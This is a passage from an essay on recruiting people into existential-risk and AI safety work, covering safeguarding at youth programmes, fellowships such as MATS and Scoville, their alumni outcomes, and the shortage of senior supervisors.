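Recruiters who work with pupils have to keep them safe, and ESPR once came close to failing. The Center for Applied Rationality, which helped to run the camp, has described how it let a man later accused of serious abuse assist there. He persuaded a member of staff to ask the camp director for permission, then invited a pupil under 18 to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. Other staff stepped in to stop this, but the pupil had already decided not to go. The Center does not believe that any students were harmed, but considers its decision to let the man help particularly unwise.

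The pupil was safe partly because several adults objected in time, and no camp should rely on that. A residential programme needs to vet everyone who works there, forbid staff from making private arrangements with pupils, and give pupils a way to complain to someone who does not work for the camp.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (2021) has asked anyone planning a programme for school pupils on effective altruism, longtermism or rationality to tell its community health team, which tries to give people good experiences of the movement. The team offered advice and contact with other organisers, though the charity has since warned that it may have less time to advise. The team thought the risks of such programmes were worth tracking and reducing, but did not normally justify significantly delaying or changing a project. Careless organisers can ignore the request, which is voluntary, but it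 may help careful ones who lack experience.

Protecting pupils also makes programmes harder to evaluate. The organisers in Australia felt they could not properly keep in touch with pupils after leaving a school, and SHIC decided against contacting them through social media. A programme can avoid this problem by asking pupils and parents at the start for permission to send a survey a few years later.

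Parents need to know what a programme is for. SHIC usually avoided the words "effective altruism", partly to keep parents and teachers from worrying that it was recruiting for a movement. It also wanted to protect its reputation if the movement became controversial, and to protect the movement from SHIC's mistakes. A reader of its closing announcement called the omission mildly dishonest. The omission also meant that interested pupils did not know what to search for. Open Philanthropy says in its grant announcements that it funds SPARC partly to make pupils more aware of effective altruism and the risks of AI, but a parent who sees only a mathematics camp may never read them. The application form is a better place for this information.

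Of the 20 teachers who answered SHIC's survey, 19 did not think any of the content was needlessly distressing. Two teachers at one school, who had not answered the survey, found the section on existential risk too alarmist for pupils of about 14. SHIC's staff thought the section might have reassured pupils, because many already thought human extinction was much more likely than experts do. But an expert's estimate may not comfort a worried 14-year-old much, and SHIC did not measure how pupils felt a week later.

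Programmes should be honest with students who are old enough to choose a career about their chances of finding work. A group could publish what its former members are doing now, including those who applied for jobs in the field and failed to get one. Recruits should also know that funding can end quickly. Atlas announced $50,000 scholarships in April 2022 and had closed by the end of 2023. Low's pupil gave up a place, or at least the plan to seek a place, in one of the most secure professions. Anyone who encourages such a choice should help the student find out what she is giving up.

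Finally, recruits must be free to leave. The Bennington study suggests that leaving becomes difficult when a student's friends, housemates and summer job all come through the same group. Organisers can encourage members to keep up other friendships and interests, and make sure that nobody has to repay a scholarship because they changed their mind. They can also ask people who leave why they did so. Open Philanthropy's survey could gather little information from these people, who may know better than anyone what a group is doing wrong.

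## Fellowships and the shortage of senior staff

A student group can interest someone in preventing a catastrophe, but it can't give them a career. The usual next step is a fellowship, which is a competitive, paid, fixed-term placement for training or research. Arms control and biosecurity had fellowships years before AI safety did, so they offer some evidence of what fellows go on to do.

### Fellowships in arms control and biosecurity

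The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship started in 1987 with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York. According to Carnegie Corporation's *Scoville Fellows* (2015), it pays recent graduates a salary for up to nine months while they work for an organisation in Washington. Carnegie Corporation's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship* (2023) records a further grant, for two years. It says that think tanks need young professionals to bring new perspectives, a reason that recruiters for existential risk work would recognise.

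The Scoville Peace Fellowship is tiny, with 222 fellowships since 1987, or about six a year, according to its *Impact*. Very low acceptance rates are not new. Carnegie Corporation's *New Scoville Peace Fellows to Address Middle East Security, Iran, CTBT* (2015) reports that three of 208 applicants, or 1.4%, won places in one round.

Many Scoville fellows get a job with their host afterwards, and 129 have earned a doctorate, law degree or master's degree. But the programme's list of later careers covers only work related to peace and security, so it doesn't show how many fellows left the field. Some did, including two former fellows listed by the Stimson Center, a think tank that has hosted several. One is a data privacy lawyer, and the other is a New York Times journalist who first stayed on at the think tank to study nuclear stability in South Asia.

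Fellows have worked at 41 organisations, only 25 of which are current partners of the programme. Many of the hosts have closed or left Washington, so even a fellow committed to arms control for life can lose the employer that trained them.

Student Pugwash USA, founded in 1979, took a cheaper approach, running conferences and campus chapters on the ethics of science. It grew out of the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. It mainly offered discussion rather than salaried posts, so it was closer to the student groups than to Scoville. The later careers of people who attended meetings are also much harder to trace than those of 222 paid fellows.

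The Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative (ELBI) mostly takes people who already have jobs. The UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), which has since moved to Johns Hopkins University, founded it in 2012 with support from the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency. The programme is part-time, with three multi-day workshops a year. For 2026 it chose 25 professionals from more than 270 applicants, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity* (2025).

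The 2015 class announced by the UPMC Center for Health Security included staff from the National Institutes of Health, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency itself. Such lists don't show what effect the programme had. A scientist at a national laboratory would probably have kept working in biosecurity without the fellowship, though she may have gained contacts in other agencies through it.

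### From application to job at MATS

MATS, originally short for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, is probably the best-known fellowship in AI safety. It began as a part-time project run by Stanford students, and by January 2026 it had supported more than 500 researchers, according to MATS (2026). Fellows spend about three months on a research project with a mentor from an AI company, a government institute or a non-profit. In summer 2026 MATS gave each fellow $15,000 and another $12,000 to spend on computing, and also provided housing, meals and travel.

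*MATS fellow selection* (2026), an unsigned analysis of the programme's records, describes how people got in that summer:

1. About 2,200 people described their background and motivation. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard.
2. A language model then scored the remaining applicants, and about 600 of them went on to the next stage.
3. These applicants chose particular mentors, whose teams ranked them. About 120 people received offers, and 63 more went on a waiting list.

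About 5% of applicants therefore got an offer. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a companion analysis, gives the formula for applicants in experimental research:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

MATS multiplied the research mark by 1 if an applicant's experience matched the mentors' work directly, by 0.85 if it came from an adjacent area and by 0.60 if it came from a distant one. An applicant with marks of 8, 6 and 7 out of ten would score 7.15 with directly relevant experience, but only 5.55 with experience from a distant field. This is sensible when fellows have only 12 weeks, but it counts against an experienced researcher who wants to change field.

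Applying can take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one applicant records spending 22 hours on a single MATS application, 13 of them on material for particular mentors, but did not get an offer. MATS has since shortened the initial form to an hour or two.

MATS's selection process is only moderately good at predicting who will do well. In three earlier rounds, information in applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings. A coding test predicted who got in but was almost unrelated to those ratings, so the analysis recommends dropping it or giving it less weight. However, mentors rated only the people MATS had accepted, so the result has the same weakness as the claim about entrance tests for physics doctorates.

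Fellows write a research plan once they arrive, and at the end they present a poster to people from the field. Research managers meet them regularly and help when a project gets stuck. About three-quarters of fellows then continue into a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. MATS chooses them based on their mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of the plan and poster.

The extension gives fellows time to finish their research, and it gives mentors longer to see how the fellows work. That helps fellows when they look for a job, because employers in AI safety put most weight on the opinion of a trusted colleague who has worked with the candidate.

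### What the alumni figures measure

In an invitation to apply, MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and that 10% helped to found an active organisation in the field. Its 2025 alumni survey drew 123 replies, but answering was voluntary, and alumni whose careers had gone well were probably more likely to reply.

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay examined more than 600 LinkedIn profiles of people from nine fellowships, including MATS, and also found that around 80% worked in AI safety. He estimates that these profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, since many people don't list their fellowship, and people who have left AI safety have less reason to list it. Clay also had to judge whether each job counted as AI safety.

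That judgement matters, because people can work on AI safety without being hired. After its spring 2024 extension, MATS found that 61% of fellows were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But a third were doing independent research, only 6% were at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. Clay found that more than 10% of fellows went on to a second fellowship, and the share was close to a third at two of the nine programmes, ERA and the Talos Network.

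Even if 80% of MATS fellows do enter the field, that figure does not measure MATS's counterfactual impact. MATS picks about one applicant in twenty, and most applicants already want to work in the field. If 60% of its fellows would have entered the field without it, MATS changed the careers of 20 in every 100. If those 20 took jobs that other good candidates would have filled, the field gained only the difference in quality between the fellows and those candidates.

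The 2025 survey suggests that this second problem is real. When asked how MATS had helped them, alumni mentioned research or technical skill 32 times, a stronger résumé 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Greater skill adds to what the field can do, but a stronger résumé mostly helps its owner get a job over someone else. It may also help employers choose well.

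*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* reports that nobody has studied the counterfactual impact of these programmes, and that several organisations publish placement figures that contradict one another. MATS could run such a study by setting aside about 27 of its 120 places in each round and allocating them by lottery among people on its waiting list. Three rounds would give it about 80 winners and more than 100 losers, enough for roughly an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 80% and 60%. MATS now runs three rounds a year, so it could recruit enough people within a year.

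### Places and jobs in 2026

The number of fellows has grown very fast. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. Its author had been in the field for only four months but asked more experienced people to check the draft. Most available figures for 2026 are estimates.

| What the figure describes | Value | Basis |
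|---|---|---|
| People finishing research fellowships in 2026 | 2,000 to 2,500 | Estimate in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, with no count shown |
| Research fellows trained in 2026 | About 2,000 | Estimate by Kairos and Constellation, two field-building organisations |
| Fellows trained for other kinds of work in 2026 | About 300 | The same estimate |
| People finishing policy and governance fellowships each year | "Mid-hundreds" | The review author's best guess |
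| Acceptance rate at many research fellowships | Under 3% | The review author's unpublished count |
| Acceptance rate at MATS, summer 2026 | About 5% | The programme's application records |

80,000 Hours, which reports the estimate by Kairos and Constellation, says just over a thousand people were working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI in 2025. If 80% of 2,000 research fellows joined them, the field would have to add 1,600 people in a single year. Fewer will be looking for work, because some fellows will go back to university or do a second fellowship, but it is hard to see how the field could employ most of those who are.

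The acceptance rates understate an applicant's chance of getting a place somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. If ten programmes each offer 30 places to the same 1,000 applicants, each accepts 3%, but together they have places for 30%. Some programmes, however, accept fewer people than they have room for. Their selection may be too strict, or too few applicants may meet the standard.

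People who want to do work other than research have far fewer places to train. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy received thousands of applications for one round of its policy fellowship, but only a few qualified people applied for a job it advertised at the same time, helping to run the fellowship. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a similar pattern in operations, the work of running an organisation's finances, staff and contracts. Adverts often attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations, though the evidence for this is anecdotal.

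A vacancy for head of operations can delay several other appointments, because someone has to organise recruitment and pay people. Grant-makers are also scarce. One estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work for AI safety, and that together they give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

### Why more junior recruits may add little

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. They told him that AI safety has many talented junior researchers but too few senior ones to supervise them. A senior researcher can guide only a few people before the guidance gets worse. Employers therefore hire people who need little supervision and are reluctant to take a chance on anyone else.

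A simple model shows why more recruits might then make no difference. Let *J* be the number of junior researchers looking for posts, *S* the number of senior researchers and *m* the number of juniors each can supervise well:

juniors who can do useful work = the smaller of *J* and *m* × *S*

With 200 senior researchers who can each supervise three people, the field has room for 600 juniors. If 2,000 are looking for places, recruiting another 500 doesn't increase the number who can be supervised. Recruiting 50 more senior researchers makes room for another 150.

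More applicants allow employers to choose better ones, but the gain is small when employers can't judge applicants accurately. If 2,000 people compete for 100 posts and another 2,000 equally able people join them, the average score of those chosen rises by about 0.28 standard deviations. Application data explain roughly a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, so actual performance would rise by only about 0.14 standard deviations. The true gain may be somewhat larger, because the correlation comes only from people whom MATS accepted.

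The model is too rigid in treating *m* as fixed. A research manager can take over project planning and regular meetings, giving a senior researcher time to advise more people on the research itself. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that a good research manager need not be a great researcher. One person who leaves research for management might therefore create several junior posts.

The evidence for the shortage is consistent but not strong. Teichman describes his report as a synthesis of impressions, and MATS chose the organisations. His interviewees also attributed some of the missing jobs to internal limits on staff numbers, which stopped a few large organisations from hiring people they could have supervised. MATS has some direct experience of the shortage. It took only 77 fellows in winter 2024–25, having added fewer mentors and fellows than it hoped. But around 86 people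 had applied to be mentors in that round, so part of the difficulty was finding mentors who met its standard.

### What employers advertise

If employers avoid people who need supervision, few of their vacancies should be open to beginners. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) collected every job that eight AI safety organisations were advertising through their own recruitment systems on 17 June 2026. Only four of the 69 jobs (6%) were open to early-career applicants, meaning that the title included a word such as "intern", "fellow" or "junior", or that the stated minimum experience was two years or less. Another 32 (46%) had senior titles such as director or chief of staff.

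The titles of the remaining 33 jobs, almost half the total, didn't clearly indicate seniority. Only 11 of the 69 adverts specified a minimum number of years of experience, and the median was four. A few of the other employers might well accept a strong recent graduate, so more jobs may be within a beginner's reach than the 6% that were clearly open to beginners.

Counting the jobs advertised on a single day also overstates the senior share of hiring, because senior posts are harder to fill and stay open longer. If an employer hires 12 juniors and 12 seniors a year, and takes one month to fill each junior post and six months to fill each senior one, then on an average day it is advertising one junior job and six senior ones. Juniors make up 14% of its advertised jobs, but half of the people it hires.

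Even so, there seem to be very few entry-level jobs for the number of fellows. If each of those four vacancies took a month to fill and the pattern held all year, the eight organisations would hire about 48 beginners through adverts. Many other employers exist, and some hire former fellows without advertising, but they would have to hire a great many to absorb most of this year's 2,000 fellows.

The count therefore supports Teichman's account of whom employers want, but not necessarily his account of why, because an organisation with plenty of supervisors would place the same adverts if it simply preferred experienced staff. AIS Hiring Snapshot found a similar share of early-career jobs at the AI company Anthropic, where most jobs are unrelated to safety. This could mean that the whole industry has turned away from beginners, in which case a shortage of AI safety supervisors would be only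 part of the explanation.

### Do AI tools reduce the need for junior staff?

Junior researchers have usually contributed by running experiments and writing code for someone else's project. AI systems now do a growing share of that work. Some teams at leading AI companies told Teichman that their way of working had completely changed in three years, and that AI agents now build entire features on their own.

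His interviewees thought experienced engineers gained more from these tools because they notice and correct badly designed code, whereas junior engineers often accept code that others later have to rewrite. The organisations expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors for technical work and more people with research taste, meaning the ability to pick promising questions and drop poor ones.

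AI tools could also make the supervision shortage worse. If a senior researcher has 12 hours a week to check other people's work and each junior's work takes four hours to check, she can supervise three people. If AI doubles what each junior produces and checking is no faster, each junior's work takes eight hours, and she can supervise only one properly. She might also spend those hours checking the output of AI agents directly.

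The effect could go the other way if AI also makes checking faster, or if juniors learn more quickly by asking an AI system questions they would otherwise take to a supervisor. Nobody has measured which effect is larger in AI safety. Teichman's interviewees described what they expected. When a reader asked how well a similar MATS report from 2024 had held up, Teichman replied that he had not formally checked but thought it broadly right. A snapshot from June 2026 can't show which effect is larger either, because there is no matching one from before these tools spread.

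Employers expect to have less need for people who are good only at carrying out instructions. Fellowships may serve students like this better by letting them choose their own questions and defend the choice, although this takes even more of a mentor's time.

### Experienced recruits and future supervisors

The obvious response to a shortage of senior staff is to recruit experienced people, some of whom could be useful almost immediately. Nearly half the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for skills in information security, according to an analysis cited in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, and banks and technology firms have been training security engineers for decades. Former officials could help in policy, where Teichman's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works and that people learn this mainly by working in it.

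Employers often hesitate to hire because they want people who are both experienced and committed to reducing existential risk. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, employers filling senior operations roles usually have to choose between committed juniors and experienced people who don't share that aim. A grant-maker interviewed for the review defended choosing young, committed people and giving them time to learn. The grant-maker argued that experience in political advocacy is overrated because advocates get so little feedback on what worked.

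That argument is reasonable for advocacy but much weaker for finance, security or managing people, where mistakes are usually noticed sooner. The grant-maker was also defending a kind of appointment they had benefited from early in their own career. For many senior posts, an employer could hire the experienced candidate and have a committed colleague set the organisation's priorities.

Existing fellowships don't suit most people in mid-career. In autumn 2026 MATS pays $5,000 a month, plus housing, for ten weeks. That is a good offer for a new graduate, but a 42-year-old engineer with a family would have to leave her job for an uncertain chance of another. ELBI's format would be much easier for her, because participants keep working and attend three workshops a year. MATS has at least broadened its range by adding a track for founders and field-builders and another for biosecurity. AI companies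 are starting programmes too. OpenAI (2026) announced a five-month safety fellowship open to engineers and other practitioners as well as researchers.

Defenders of recruiting students reply that future supervisors can only come from today's juniors. Suppose 100 supervisors train three juniors each, and a quarter of those juniors are supervising others five years later. If 4% of the original supervisors leave each year, 82 remain after five years, and the 75 trained juniors bring the total to 157. Employers who hire only experienced people save time at first but are later short of supervisors. Each employer also has a reason to let others do the training, since a junior may leave for a competitor as soon as she becomes useful.

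The word "only" is too strong. An experienced manager can supervise an operations team after learning something about the field, and a professor of computer science already knows how to supervise researchers. But people probably need years of work on AI safety to judge which questions in it are worth asking, so the reply is stronger for research than for management or security.

The argument also supports less recruiting than its defenders may think. In the example, 300 juniors can become supervisors because someone is training them. Another 300 without anyone to train them would add few supervisors, however talented they were. The argument therefore supports creating more supervised first jobs and longer placements rather than sending more students into a three-month programme. And if powerful AI arrives within five years, most of the new supervisors will be ready too late to help.

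### Guzey's objection

In *Why you shouldn't build your career around existential risk*, the writer Alexey Guzey argues that people whose jobs and reputations depend on a danger have a reason to keep believing in it, because they would lose both if the danger turned out to be small or someone removed it. He cites the writer Patrick MacKenzie's remark that a problem gets solved if you make it someone's project and stays unsolved if you make it someone's job.

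Guzey calls part of his argument almost metaphysical, because he believes that paying attention to something brings more of it into the world. The argument about incentives doesn't need that belief, and it has two versions. The much more plausible one is that someone who has spent ten years on a danger could easily overestimate it, or fail to notice that it has passed, without being dishonest. Organisations have the same difficulty, since few tell their donors that their work is no longer needed. The other version is that people would make a catastrophe more likely to protect their salaries, but few would do this, not least because they would die in it.

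People paid to deal with a problem have an incentive to believe that it persists, but they do not always act on that incentive. Public health workers eradicated smallpox even though some of their jobs depended on the disease. They could, however, count cases, which gave them an agreed test of success. Existential risk research has no such test, so a researcher could believe in a danger for decades without finding evidence that required her to reconsider.

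Guzey accepts that people should work on stopping an asteroid due to hit the Earth in ten years, because they would deal with it and then move on. Researchers who expect powerful AI within a few years could say the same of their own work. His objection applies better to those who expect to spend forty years in the field.

He also counts as a loss what these people might have done instead, such as curing diseases or advancing physics. He says that many of them were drawn in by frightening thought experiments at school or college and are now stuck. This would be a serious charge against recruiters if it were common, but he offers no figures. The Scoville fellows who became a lawyer and a journalist were evidently able to change careers.

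People with skills that other employers want can probably leave the field more easily. A security engineer who decides at 45 that the danger is overblown can go back to working at a bank. Someone who joined at 19, trained only in AI safety and has worked only for AI safety organisations would find it much harder to leave, and so has more reason not to change their mind. Recruiters can reduce that pressure by encouraging students to learn skills that are useful elsewhere, and funders can help by paying researchers who conclude that a risk is smaller than people thought.
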